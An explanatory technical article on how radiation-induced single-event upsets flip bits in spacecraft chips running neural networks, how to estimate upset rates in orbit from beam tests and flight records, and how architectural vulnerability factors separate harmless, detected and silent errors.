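# Single-event upsets in neural networks on spacecraft: how radiation faults reach the output

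## How a particle strike flips a bit

A single-event upset (SEU) happens when one energetic particle passes through a computer chip and flips a stored bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The particle does no lasting damage, but the bit stays wrong until the computer overwrites it with the correct value. SEUs are one type of single-event effect (SEE), which is any disturbance of a circuit caused by one particle. In 1972, ground controllers lost contact with a Hughes satellite for 96 seconds. Engineers attributed the lapse to a single particle and published the first paper on the subject in 1975.

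Satellites now also run neural networks, where a flipped bit in one of the millions of numbers may have no effect or may produce a wrong answer that arrives on time and in the usual format. Such an error is harder for an operator to notice than the crash a flipped bit may cause in an ordinary program. Estimating how often these errors happen requires first understanding how a particle strike affects the silicon.

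### What the chip stores

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and sends the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, usually before launch. Running the trained network on new data is called inference. During inference, the chip computes new intermediate results, called activations, for every image or sensor reading.

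A computer stores a network's weights and activations as bits, commonly 8, 16 or 32 per number. A large network's weights are in DRAM, the dense main memory beside the processor. The processor copies portions of them into SRAM, a faster memory on the chip. Flip-flops, which store one bit each, hold the numbers the arithmetic units are currently using, and logic gates multiply and add them. A particle can strike any of these circuits, and the physics differs somewhat between them.

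*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda et al., 2026), which presents a design for a satellite's neural-network accelerator, gives two reasons for running neural networks in orbit. Cameras and other sensors collect far more raw data than the radio link to the ground can carry, so a satellite that recognises clouds can discard useless pictures and send the rest. In crowded orbits, satellites also need to navigate and avoid collisions without waiting for a human. The paper treats an occasional wrong output from a cloud filter as acceptable, but in collision avoidance a single flipped bit could hide an approaching object or set off a bad manoeuvre.

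Manufacturers can make chips that resist radiation, for example by building the transistors on a buried layer of insulator. But space and defence customers buy few chips, and Tedeschi and colleagues note that such small orders hardly justify the cost of a special manufacturing process at the transistor sizes a fast accelerator needs. Their design adds redundant circuits instead. Many satellite builders cannot commission a chip at all, so they fly commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware, which is not designed for space radiation.

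### From a track in silicon to a pulse of current

A charged particle crossing silicon knocks electrons loose from the atoms along its path, a process called ionisation. Each freed electron leaves a vacancy, or hole, which moves through the crystal like a positive charge. In a plain block of silicon, the electrons and holes would recombine harmlessly. They can cause a fault when the track runs through a junction, the boundary between two differently treated regions of a transistor. When the transistor is off, a strong electric field across this boundary pulls electrons one way and holes the other.

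*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) describes the sequence of events after an ion strike. The ion leaves a narrow cylinder of electrons and holes. The charge imbalance then briefly distorts the junction into a funnel that extends down along the track, so the field pulls in charge from deeper in the silicon. When the funnel collapses, the remaining charge spreads more slowly by diffusion, and some of it later reaches the same junction or a neighbouring one.

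A particle strike produces a short pulse of current in the circuit. *Modeling the Impact of Device and Pipeline Scaling* (Shivakumar, Kistler and colleagues, 2002) approximates this pulse with a formula in which the current rises steeply and falls more gradually. In the paper's example of 100 femtocoulombs of charge (a femtocoulomb, fC, is a millionth of a billionth of a coulomb) in a chip of the 100-nanometre generation, the current peaks after about 10 picoseconds and is nearly gone after 100 picoseconds.

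How much charge a particle leaves behind depends on its linear energy transfer, or LET. This is the energy it gives up per unit length of its path, divided by the density of the material, and the usual unit is MeV·cm²/mg. Vanderbilt University's *Critical Charge and Threshold LET* supplies the constants for turning LET into charge. Silicon has a density of 2.32 grams per cubic centimetre, so a particle with an LET of 1 loses about 0.23 MeV in each micrometre. Every electron-hole pair costs 3.6 electronvolts, which makes some 64,000 pairs, and the electrons among them carry about 10 fC. Hence:

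charge deposited (fC) ≈ 10.3 × LET × path length in silicon (µm)

An ion with an LET of 10 that crosses one micrometre of silicon therefore deposits about 100 fC.

The critical charge is the smallest charge that flips a bit when a circuit node collects it. *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* (Chatterjee, 2020), a review of how upsets change as transistors shrink, cites simulations in which the critical charge of a flip-flop fell from 1.8 fC in the 28-nanometre generation to 0.9 fC, or about 5,600 electrons, at 16 nanometres. For main memory, *Soft Error Susceptibility of 4F2 DRAM and FeRAM* (Biswas, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated critical charge of 0.6 to 1.8 fC for a compact new DRAM cell, depending on the size of its capacitor. The ion in the example deposits 55 to 170 times the critical charge of this cell.

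Upsetting the DRAM cell takes a much higher LET than the formula alone predicts. By the formula, an LET of 0.06 to 0.17 over one micrometre deposits enough charge. In simulations by Biswas and colleagues, which used ion tracks one micrometre long, upsets began only at an LET of about 3 to 6, which is 35 to 50 times higher. Only charge that reaches or leaves the storage node contributes to an upset, and most of the charge the ion deposits does neither. The formula therefore gives a sense of scale, but the actual threshold of a part has to come from a detailed simulation of the cell or from a particle-beam test.

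### Heavy ions and protons

Heavy ions, such as iron nuclei, upset circuits directly by ionisation. At a given speed, a particle's LET is roughly proportional to the square of its charge. An iron nucleus has 26 times the charge of a proton, so it ionises nearly 700 times as densely.

A 100 MeV proton has an LET of only about 0.006. It deposits about 0.06 fC per micrometre, a tenth of the lowest critical charge in the ordinary DRAM cell above, even if every electron reached the right place. An iron nucleus at the same speed has an LET of about 4, which is within the range where the simulated DRAM cells began to fail. Fast protons do most of their harm indirectly, by colliding with silicon nuclei and breaking them up or knocking them out of place. The fragments are heavy and slow, so they leave short, dense tracks. These collisions are rare, but a satellite encounters a great many protons.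 Neutrons, which have no charge and cannot ionise directly, upset circuits on the ground in the same way.

Low-energy protons are an exception. A proton that has almost stopped ionises far more densely, with an LET of around 0.5 in the last micrometre or so of its path, which frees about 5 fC of charge per micrometre. This was too little to matter for older memories. Biswas and colleagues also simulated a denser kind of DRAM with no separate capacitor. Its critical charge was 0.04 to 0.12 fC, about 250 electrons in the smallest case, and it failed at an LET between 0.2 and 1. A slow proton's LET falls within that range, so protons could upset this type of memory without hitting a nucleus.

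### How memory cells go wrong

An SRAM cell stores its bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits whose output is always the opposite of their input. Each inverter drives the other, so the loop has two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1. When an ion strikes the off transistor on the high-voltage side of the loop, electrons collect there and pull the voltage down. Another transistor on the same side, which is still on, supplies current to pull it back up. If the voltage recovers quickly, the bit is unchanged. If it stays low long enough, the opposite inverter switches, and its new output shuts off the transistor that was restoring the voltage. This leaves the loop stable in the wrong state. Flip-flops use the same kind of loop and fail the same way.

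Some designs resist at least the weaker particles. *Self-Heating and Radiation Hardness Studies of 3nm GAA-FET-Based SRAM* (2026) simulated memory cells of the 3-nanometre generation, in which the transistor's gate wraps all the way around the channel. With suitable insulation under the transistors, the cells survived every simulated strike at 14.4 fC per micrometre, the most that a single alpha particle should deposit. (Alpha particles are helium nuclei, and traces of radioactive material in chip packaging emit them.) By the conversion above, this is an LET of about 1.4. The result is encouraging for computers on the ground, but it is little evidence that the cells would survive in orbit, where an iron nucleus can have an LET several times higher.

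DRAM has no loop to restore a disturbed bit. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor controls whether charge can flow between the capacitor and a shared wire, the bit line. When the cell is idle, the transistor is off and the bit line rests at half the supply voltage. Biswas and colleagues studied what happens when an ion passes through this transistor. The electrons left the channel quickly, but the holes were trapped because the new vertical transistors often lack the contact that would drain them. Their positive charge lowered the barrier that keeps the transistor off, so it briefly conducted. Charge then flowed between the capacitor and the bit line, moving the capacitor's voltage toward half the supply voltage, down if it held a 1 and up if it held a 0.

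A small change in a memory cell's voltage can flip its bit. Removing 0.6 femtocoulombs of charge from a 3-femtofarad capacitor changes its voltage by 0.2 volts. When the computer next reads the cell, an amplifier compares the faint signal on the bit line with a reference, drives it fully to 0 or 1, and writes the result back. If the voltage change has moved the signal to the wrong side of the reference, the amplifier writes the wrong value back at full strength.

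In the same simulations, idle cells were vulnerable, but ions with an LET as high as 200 had no effect during a write. The bit line holds the capacitor at the intended voltage during a write, so there is no voltage difference to drive a leak. This matters for neural networks because nearly all the weights in a large memory are idle at any given moment. Ferroelectric memory, which stores a bit in the polarisation of a material instead of in loose charge, withstood an LET of up to 200 while idle, but its threshold dropped to 15 for cells that shared a row with a cell in use.

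### Pulses in logic

A particle strike on a logic gate can flip a bit only indirectly, because logic gates store nothing. The strike produces a single-event transient (SET), a brief false voltage that travels from gate to gate and becomes an error only if a storage element captures it. Shivakumar and colleagues describe three effects that can prevent this capture, together called masking.

Logical masking occurs when the pulse arrives at a gate whose other inputs already determine its output. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0. Multipliers form their partial products with AND gates, so an activation of zero blocks many pulses from the weight that might otherwise get through.

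In electrical masking, a short pulse weakens at each gate in a chain until it disappears. Each gate takes time to switch, which makes the pulse's edges less steep. If the pulse ends before a gate has switched completely, that gate passes a smaller pulse to the next one.

Finally, a flip-flop samples its input only at instants set by the clock, so a pulse that starts and ends between them is not stored. This is called latching-window masking. If the circuit samples once every nanosecond, a 50-picosecond pulse has about a one in twenty chance of being present when the flip-flop samples. Doubling the clock speed doubles that chance.

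Errors from logic did not grow as Shivakumar and colleagues predicted in 2002. Faster clocks and quicker transistors weaken both the timing and the electrical protection, so they expected these errors to increase by nine orders of magnitude between 1992 and 2011, until they matched errors from unprotected memory. According to Chatterjee, overheating stopped the rise in clock speeds in the mid-2000s, and processors settled at a few gigahertz. In tests with alpha particles, logic at the 16- and 7-nanometre generations produced no errors up to 1.2 gigahertz, probably because the pulses had become too narrow to get through the chain of gates.

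Alpha particles are weak by the standards of space radiation, though, and Chatterjee still expects logic errors to be a significant hazard for fast processing on satellites. Part of the reason is that space designers usually protect flip-flops with redundancy, so logic accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Smaller transistors

One might expect each generation of chips to be easier to upset than the last, because critical charge falls along with supply voltage and the size of the circuit. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes* takes that view. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) takes nearly the opposite one, that modern commercial logic has become more tolerant of radiation as a by-product of shrinking. Both have a point, and an equation that Shivakumar and colleagues borrowed from earlier work on SRAM shows why:

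upset rate ∝ particle flux × sensitive area × exp(−critical charge / collection efficiency)

Flux is the number of particles crossing each square centimetre per second. Collection efficiency, also in femtocoulombs, measures how much charge the device gathers from a strike. A smaller transistor has a smaller sensitive area, which lowers the rate. Its critical charge is also lower, but it gathers less charge, so the effect on the rate per unit of area depends on the ratio of critical charge to collection efficiency. This ratio is in an exponent, so a drop from 3 to 2 raises the rate per unit of area by a factor of 2.7.

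Someone choosing a chip for a satellite cannot infer its sensitivity to radiation from the size of its transistors, because error rates have both fallen and risen as transistors shrank. Chatterjee shows that errors per SRAM bit fell steadily down to the 7-nanometre generation, with an especially large drop when manufacturers replaced flat transistors with FinFETs, whose channel is a thin upright fin with only a narrow connection to the silicon below. In *Soft Error Characterization of D-FFs at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology*, Xiong, Feeley and colleagues found that 5-nanometre flip-flops had about twice the error rate of 7-nanometre ones. The rate rose by 148 per cent for alpha particles but by only 26 per cent for high-energy neutrons, and they attribute the overall rise to critical charge having fallen further than collected charge. In *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER*,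 Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) measured a lower sensitivity per bit at 3 nanometres than at 5.

The upset rate per chip may not fall even when the rate per bit does, because designers use the space they save to add more bits. Chatterjee estimates that the two effects roughly cancel for chips of equal area, while Tedeschi and colleagues expect the total to rise in neural-network accelerators because these contain so many arithmetic units and so much storage. DRAM has gained less from shrinking than logic has. *Compute System Organization* describes DRAM as still more sensitive than logic, along with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked form of DRAM that large AI processors use. These memories hold a large network's weights.

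### Several bits at once

The cloud of charge around an ion's track depends on the ion and the silicon, so it stays about the same size as transistors shrink, and more of them fit inside it. One particle can then flip several neighbouring bits, which is called a multiple-cell upset (MCU). The particle's direction also affects which transistors it hits. In the simulated 3-nanometre SRAM, a particle travelling along the channels could pass through two transistors of the same type, and one travelling diagonally could hit two of opposite types.

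Multiple-cell upsets made up a smaller share of the total at 16 nanometres than at 28, although Chatterjee would have expected an ion to affect nine times as many cells at 16 nanometres based on cell size alone. This suggests that the narrow fins collect much less of the surrounding charge. Weak particles mostly flip single cells, but heavy ions have still flipped dozens at once in 5-nanometre memory, and lowering the supply voltage to save power makes the clusters larger. The clusters tend to be long and thin because charge spreads easily among cells that share a region of silicon and poorly across the junctions between regions.

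The effect of a cluster of flipped bits on a neural network depends on the memory layout. Adjacent cells may hold bits of a single weight or one bit each of several weights. Designers often separate the bits of each word because simple error-correcting codes can repair one wrong bit in a word but not several.

### Names for what happens next

SPENVIS, the European Space Agency's online system for modelling the space environment, divides single-event effects into destructive and non-destructive ones. In latch-up, a destructive effect, a particle switches on an unintended path between the power supply and ground, current surges through it, and the chip may burn out unless something cuts the power. Accumulated dose is slow wear from all the radiation a part absorbs over months and years, rather than the effect of a single particle. Both matter when choosing parts, but neither is a soft error,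 which is a wrong bit or false pulse in hardware that remains undamaged.

A soft error can still stop a device or system from working until it is restarted or reset, for instance by flipping a bit in a control register. This is called a single-event functional interrupt (SEFI). A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is one that the system detects but cannot correct, and many test reports count crashes and hangs as DUEs. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result with no sign that anything failed. For example, a cloud detector might label a clear picture overcast, causing the satellite to delete it.

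## Estimating how many upsets to expect in orbit

To estimate how often radiation will flip a network's bits, an engineer needs the number of particles that reach the chip, the chip's sensitivity to them, the number of bits in memory, and how long those bits stay there. Models of the space environment give the particle count for a chosen orbit, and tests of the chip in a particle beam measure its sensitivity.

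### Where the particles are

Most upsets in low Earth orbit come from protons that Earth's magnetic field has trapped in a belt around the planet. The field is slightly off-centre, so the belt comes closest to the ground over Brazil and the ocean to its east. Satellites a few hundred kilometres up encounter most of their trapped protons in this region, called the South Atlantic Anomaly.

*Lessons Learned from Radiation Induced Effects on Solid State Recorders and Memories* (Ladbury, Poivey and colleagues, 2013) reviews decades of flight data for NASA. One example is SeaStar, a satellite in a near-polar orbit at 705 kilometres that stored its data in commercial DRAM. On a typical day in July 2000, more than 80 per cent of its upsets occurred in the South Atlantic Anomaly, where it spent 5 per cent of its time. The upset rate there was therefore about 75 times the rate elsewhere.

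Galactic cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, caused the other upsets that day. They are far scarcer than trapped protons, but they include the heavy ions that upset circuits directly. Earth's magnetic field deflects most of them near the equator and lets many more in near the poles, so an orbit's inclination, its angle to the equator, affects how many reach a satellite. Geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, and deep space have no trapped protons energetic enough to matter, so cosmic rays set the everyday upset rate there.

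Solar storms add protons and heavier ions for hours or days. During a large storm on 14 July 2000, SeaStar's upsets rose sharply at high latitudes but hardly changed in the South Atlantic Anomaly. Only five storms between January 1999 and June 2002 raised its upset rate noticeably, and all five were rich in protons with energies above roughly 60 to 100 MeV. Storms had no reported effect on upsets aboard the Mir space station or the X-ray Timing Explorer (XTE), a telescope that stayed within 23 degrees of the equator.

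In low orbits, the upset rate rises steeply with altitude. The CRUX experiment flew on an elongated orbit that carried the same SRAM chips through the proton belt at many heights. Their upset rate was 8 to 11 times higher at 1,300 kilometres than at 700, and 20 to 30 times higher at 2,500, near the belt's peak. XTE had about 250 upsets a day in July 1996, at 573 kilometres, and about 70 a day six years later, after its orbit had sunk to 520. Ladbury and colleagues attribute the drop to altitude, but the Sun's much higher activity in 2002 probably caused some of it.

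An active Sun lowers the background upset rate. Its magnetic field keeps more cosmic rays out of the inner solar system, and its radiation swells Earth's upper atmosphere, which then absorbs more trapped protons. SeaStar's monthly upset rate fell as the number of sunspots rose. A mission flown in years when the Sun is quiet is likely to have more background upsets and fewer solar storms.

Shielding helps mainly against solar storms. Solar protons tend to have less energy than cosmic rays, and a few millimetres of aluminium stop many of them but do little against cosmic rays or the faster trapped protons. Engineers commonly assume 2.5 millimetres of aluminium in every direction. According to Ladbury and colleagues, this assumption is often good enough for estimating the background rate but can produce large errors for a storm, when the exact thickness around the chip matters.

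### From particles to a rate

A chip's cross section measures its sensitivity to upsets. It is the number of upsets in a beam test divided by the fluence (the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre). Dividing this by the number of bits gives the cross section per bit. If 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre flip 100 bits in a memory of a million bits, the cross section is 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) gives this as the typical value for commercial SRAM below 100 nanometres, with variation of about a factor of ten between generations.

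If every particle were alike, the upset rate would be the flux multiplied by the cross section. A million protons per square centimetre per day would give this memory 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day. Real particles vary, and so does the cross section, so the calculation has to add up the contributions across the whole range. For heavy ions, sorted by their LET (L), the formula is:

upsets per bit per day = ∫ Φ(L) × σ(L) dL

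Here Φ(L) is the daily flux of ions at each LET behind the shielding, and σ(L) is the cross section per bit. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which models the economics of computing in space, uses the same integral and multiplies it by the number of bits. Protons need a separate calculation with energy in place of LET, because they cause upsets mostly through nuclear collisions. The total upset rate is the sum of the ion and proton rates.

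Beam tests often fire ions straight down into the chip, but in orbit ions arrive from all directions, and those that enter at an angle travel further through a memory cell and leave more charge. In *Soft Error Rate in Space*, Zebrev, Samotaev and colleagues (2025) derive a formula that starts from straight-down test results and averages over every direction, which raises the predicted rate. Their method also counts upsets from low-LET ions, which they consider very important for modern chips because so little charge can upset these chips.

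Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping telescope, provides a good example of how much the low end matters. It flew from 2014 at a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, with seven identical computers built from commercial PowerPC processors and commercial SDRAM, a common type of DRAM. Hansen, Hillman and colleagues, from the computers' manufacturer, Airbus and the agency, published the ground tests and flight results in a 2018 manuscript on the manufacturer's website. They described each part's cross section with a Weibull curve, the usual choice in this field:

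σ(L) = σ_sat × {1 − exp[−((L − L₀)/W)^s]}

L₀ is the LET at which upsets begin, σ_sat is the curve's plateau at high LET, and W and s set how quickly the curve rises. The processor and the SDRAM had nearly the same plateau, about 3×10⁻⁹ square centimetres per bit. But the processor's curve began at an LET of 0.1 and rose quickly (W = 10, s = 1.5), while the SDRAM's began at 0.95 and rose slowly (W = 50, s = 2.8). At an LET of 3, typical of an iron nucleus in cosmic rays, these values make a processor bit about 1,200 times as sensitive as an SDRAM bit.

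Low-LET ions are much more common than high-LET ions, so this difference affects the final upset rates. Hansen and colleagues calculated 6.6×10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day for the processor and 3.4×10⁻¹¹ for the SDRAM, a difference of a factor of about 1,900 between two parts of the same computer with the same assumed shielding. An upset rate for an orbit is therefore of little use unless the chip is specified.

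### Twenty-five million weights

Suppose a satellite carries a network with 25 million weights of 8 bits each, or 2×10⁸ bits. The expected number of upsets is:

N = rate per bit × number of bits × time

At 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day, N is 2 for one day. Upsets arrive at random, so some days will have none and others four or five. If they are independent and the average rate is steady, the chance of at least one is:

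P = 1 − e^(−N)

P is 86 per cent for N = 2 and 9.5 per cent for N = 0.1. For smaller values of N, the two are almost equal.

The time in the formula is how long the data have been in powered memory since they were last known to be correct. Suppose the satellite switches its computer on for ten minutes, loads a clean copy of the weights, processes some pictures and switches off. N is then 0.014 for the session, a 1.4 per cent chance of an upset. This assumes that the clean copy stays intact in storage between sessions. Ladbury and colleagues report that, in the flash memories they reviewed, particles could disturb the reading circuits during reads but did not alter the stored bits. Writing to flash was far more vulnerable.

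The timing of the session can matter more than its length. If the satellite's upsets follow SeaStar's pattern, the chance of an upset during a ten-minute session is 20 per cent in the South Atlantic Anomaly and about 0.3 per cent elsewhere. An operator could run the network outside the anomaly, or adjust the network's protection to the radiation level.

An estimate that counts only upsets during an inference will be too low, because the weights stay in memory between inferences and a flipped bit stays wrong until the weights are reloaded. *Neuromorphic Satellite Intelligence* (TP and Agnihotri, 2026) considers a network with 4 million bits of memory and an inference that lasts one millisecond. At 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day, it obtains 4.6×10⁻¹⁰ upsets per inference and calls the burden negligible over such short windows. This is the chance that a bit flips during that millisecond. If nobody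 reloads the weights for five years, the same rate gives about 73 upsets.

Activations have less time to collect upsets because the computer soon overwrites them. If a network's activations took up as much memory as its weights, in the same type of memory, but lasted only 50 milliseconds in every minute, they would collect about one upset for every 1,200 in the weights. For a network that stays loaded, the weights therefore usually account for most of the upsets in a first estimate.

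### Why published rates disagree

Three recent papers on neural networks for satellites use rates of 5×10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day for low Earth orbit. For the network above, these give 0.1, 2 and 200 upsets a day. An engineer who assumed the lowest rate might reload the weights once a week, but at the highest rate an upset would occur about every seven minutes.

The lowest rate comes from Tedeschi and colleagues, who credit it to *Open-source IP cores for space* (Di Mascio, Menicucci and colleagues, 2021), a review of how soft errors cause space processors to fail. Tedeschi and colleagues present it as an estimate for low orbits in general, without an altitude or a shielding thickness. They also quote a rate about nine times higher, 4.66×10⁻⁹, for a specific 28-nanometre SRAM chip built on an insulating layer, in geostationary orbit when the Sun is quiet.

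TP and Agnihotri use the middle figure, which is a plausible round number. They state an altitude of 600 kilometres and 2 millimetres of aluminium, but they don't name a chip or a source, so readers can't check the figure against a measurement.

Ma and Bloom use the highest rate and credit it to Falguére, Boscher and colleagues (2002), whose paper *In-flight observations of the radiation environment and its effects on devices* reports on an experiment aboard the Argentine satellite SAC-C. The satellite flew in a near-polar orbit at 707 kilometres, and the data run from November 2000 to June 2002. The memory chips on board were SRAMs of at most 4 megabits and DRAMs of at most 64 megabits, so a rate from that flight describes chips more than two decades old. The rate also fits poorly with Ma and Bloom's own cross section for newer SRAM. At 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit, a rate of 10⁻⁶ would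 require 100 million energetic particles per square centimetre every day.

The assumed upset rate strongly affects Ma and Bloom's results. They calculate that one of their unprotected test networks would take 1.7 years to accumulate enough flipped bits to raise its error by 5 per cent. At the rate that Tedeschi and colleagues quote, it would take about 3,500 years.

Data from other flights do support high rates. In *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) cite three years of records from commercial memories on the ocean-monitoring satellite Jason-2, which averaged about 4.76×10⁻⁷ upsets per bit per day. They calculate that at that rate, a program occupying 40 megabytes would suffer more than 150 upsets a day. But Jason-2 flew at 1,336 kilometres, well into the proton belt. If the altitude ratio from CRUX applies to its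 memories, their rate at 700 kilometres would have been about 5×10⁻⁸.

The data recorder on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter is at the other extreme. Ladbury and colleagues report 0.0031 upsets per day for each of its 512-megabit SDRAM chips, or about 6×10⁻¹² per bit per day. They give a range of 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day for SDRAM in general, which is low because the cells shrank faster than they became easier to upset.

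The table applies these rates to the same 2×10⁸ bits. The XTE rates are the spacecraft's daily upsets divided by the 512 megabits in its recorder. The Gaia rates are half the calculated values, in line with the flight results below.

| Memory and orbit | Upsets per bit per day | Upsets per day in 25 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, SDRAM | 6×10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| Gaia, SDRAM | 1.7×10⁻¹¹ | 0.003 |
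| Low Earth orbit, general estimate | 5×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| 600 km, chip not named | 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| Gaia, processor | 3.3×10⁻⁸ | 7 |
| XTE at 520 km, SRAM | 1.3×10⁻⁷ | 26 |
| XTE at 573 km, SRAM | 4.7×10⁻⁷ | 93 |
| Jason-2 at 1,336 km, several memories | 4.8×10⁻⁷ | 95 |
| Low Earth orbit, credited to SAC-C at 707 km | 10⁻⁶ | 200 |

The type of chip probably explains most of the spread between the three quoted rates. Gaia's two parts differ by a factor of 1,900 in the same environment, which is almost as large as the factor of 2,000 across the three rates. In low orbits, altitude can change the rate by a factor of ten or more. Averaging also matters, because a daily mean greatly understates the rate during a pass through the anomaly and overstates it for the rest of the orbit.

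The latest flight records in the table, from Gaia, end in 2017, and none of the records covers the newest memories. They give no basis for choosing a row for an accelerator with 5-nanometre SRAM or stacked high-bandwidth memory, so such an accelerator needs its own beam test.

### Predictions against flight records

Even with good test data, a predicted rate can be wrong by a factor of ten. Ladbury and colleagues compared predictions with flight records in 53 cases and found that a careful calculation usually came within a factor of ten of the long-term average. Most errors were overestimates, because engineers make cautious assumptions. In 13 cases, however, the real rate was higher than predicted, by about 14 times in the worst case.

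Several of the large errors came from limited testing. One SRAM on CRUX had been tested with protons at only one energy, and the prediction for it was 55 times too high. Predictions were within a factor of two for two sets of DRAMs that were tested with protons at three or more energies. Chips of the same type also differed by up to a factor of 12, so two or three test samples may not represent the chips that fly.

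The upset rate can also depend on the data a memory holds. In one SRAM on CRUX, 98 per cent of the flips turned a 1 into a 0. The rate for a network stored in such a chip would depend on how many 1s its weights contain.

The calculated rates for Gaia were among the better matches, at about double what the spacecraft experienced for both the processor and the SDRAM. Hansen and colleagues expected the processor rate to be too high because they had deliberately assumed that the processor collected charge from a much deeper layer of silicon than it did.

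Solar storms raised Gaia's upset rates far less than they raised the proton flux. In January 2014 the flux of protons above 10 MeV rose 6,900-fold, but the processors' upset rate rose only 6.3-fold and the SDRAM's 2.8-fold. A series of storms in June 2015 raised the flux 1,900-fold and had no visible effect on either rate. One reason is that a 10 MeV proton stops in less than a millimetre of aluminium. Over 100-day periods, the processors' upset rate correlated with the flux of cosmic rays (coefficients of 0.73 to 0.79) and showed almost no relation to solar protons. The SDRAM had too few upsets to show a clear link to either.

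These results cast doubt on the highest storm rates as working estimates. Tedeschi and colleagues quote rates of up to 10⁻² per bit per day for extreme solar events in geostationary orbit, which would flip 2 million of the network's bits in a day. The standard storm models of the 1990s overestimated upsets from the July 2000 storm by orders of magnitude on two spacecraft. But Gaia flew during a weak solar maximum, so its record cannot rule out a much worse storm. A designer could treat 10⁻² as a case the satellite must survive, perhaps by switching the computer off, and use a multiplier of about ten for ordinary storms.

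The formula for P also assumes, often wrongly, that every flipped bit is an independent event. In the early years of the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's recorder, 14 events caused over 90 per cent of the flipped bits. In these events a particle probably upset a memory chip's control circuits, which can corrupt hundreds or thousands of addresses at once. N should therefore count particle strikes, and these block errors need a separate estimate, which will be rough. The predicted rate of block errors for this recorder was about 100 times the observed rate, because such errors are rare in beam tests and interrupt the test when they happen.

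A sensible first estimate for the example network would therefore be a range. If a beam test and an orbit model give 2 upsets a day, the designer should plan for 0.2 to 20 a day, and for an occasional day when a whole block of weights is corrupted.

### Why an upset rate is not a failure rate

Gaia's computers had upsets throughout the period that Hansen and colleagues studied, but none caused a failure or affected the mission. Each computer ran three processors in parallel and used majority voting to override any whose output differed, and an error-correcting code repaired corrupted data in the SDRAM.

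A flipped bit may also do no harm in a computer without such protection. Wang and colleagues found that an error in a network's weights does not always change its result, and that some layers are much more sensitive than others. To estimate the failure rate, an engineer multiplies the upset rate by the fraction of upsets that change the outcome. That fraction varies between parts of the computer. A strike on a control register may stop the whole system, although registers hold so few bits that they barely affect N.

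One harmful upset can also produce many wrong answers, because the network could keep misreading pictures until the computer reloads its weights. If one flip in a hundred changed the example network's decisions, then at 2 upsets a day a harmful one would occur about every 50 days.

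## Which upsets vanish, which stop the computer and which pass silently

The fraction of upsets that do harm depends on where the flipped bit is, whether the hardware checks it, and what the program does with its value.

### What can happen to one flipped bit

Computer architects classify the outcomes with a decision tree that Shubhendu Mukherjee, Joel Emer and Steven Reinhardt published in 2005. Yan (2023) explains the tree in *Reliable Architectures*, an MIT lecture, with slides by Emer.

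A flipped bit is harmless if the computer overwrites it before reading it. This happens, for example, when a particle hits memory holding an activation that the next layer has already used.

If the computer reads the flipped bit and the hardware has no check on it, the outcome depends on how the program uses the value. A flip in a weight is still benign if the program multiplies that weight by an activation of zero. If the wrong value changes the program's result, the outcome is silent data corruption (SDC).

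Some hardware can correct the flipped bit as the computer reads it, and the program continues with the right value. Other hardware can only detect the error, so it has to raise an alarm, usually by stopping the program. This outcome is called a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). A DUE is true if the wrong value would have changed the result, and false if it would have made no difference. The hardware raises the same alarm in both cases because the program has not yet used the value.

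Suppose a memory has 100 upsets a year, each of which flips one bit. The computer reads 50 of these bits before overwriting them, and 30 of the 50 would change the program's result. With no protection, the memory causes 30 silent errors a year, and the other 70 flips are harmless. A check that only detects errors turns the 30 silent errors into true DUEs and adds 20 false DUEs from the bits that were read but would not have changed the result. All 50 DUEs interrupt the computer, so the number of harmful events rises from 30 to 50.

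This is a good trade-off for a cloud detector, which can process the picture again. It is less clearly good for a satellite during an avoidance manoeuvre, where a false alarm could interrupt a computation that would have been correct.

### The fraction of upsets that matter

The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is the fraction of faults in a hardware structure that change the program's visible outcome. It converts an upset rate into an error rate:

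error rate = raw upset rate × AVF

In the example above, the unprotected memory has an AVF of 30 per cent for silent errors. With detection, its AVF is zero for silent errors and 50 per cent for DUEs. A chip's total error rate is the sum of the error rates of all its structures.

The AVF varies widely between structures. A processor's branch predictor predicts which instruction will come next, and a wrong prediction slows the program but never changes its result, so Yan gives it an AVF of zero. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, has an AVF close to 100 per cent.

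One way to calculate an AVF is to find how much of the time a bit holds something the program still needs. Yan divides the life of a number in a cache, a small memory close to the processor, into five equal intervals. The space is empty during the first and last. The second interval runs from loading the number to its first read, the third from the first read to the second, and the fourth from the second read to the number's removal. A flip matters only if the program later reads the flipped value, which can happen only in the second and third intervals, so the AVF is 40 per cent. If the program never uses the result of the second read, the AVF drops to 20 per cent.

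For a network that stays loaded, this method counts nearly every flip in the weights as harmful, because the computer will read all the weights again at the next inference. The result is an upper limit, since an error in the weights does not always change the network's answer. Finding the real fraction of harmful flips requires tests on the network itself.

Yan reports figures for an instruction queue, which holds instructions until the processor runs them. In simulations of general-purpose software on a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2, the unprotected queue had an AVF of 29 per cent. Adding error detection more than doubled the share of upsets that caused errors, to 62 per cent, with 29 per cent causing true DUEs and 33 per cent causing false ones.

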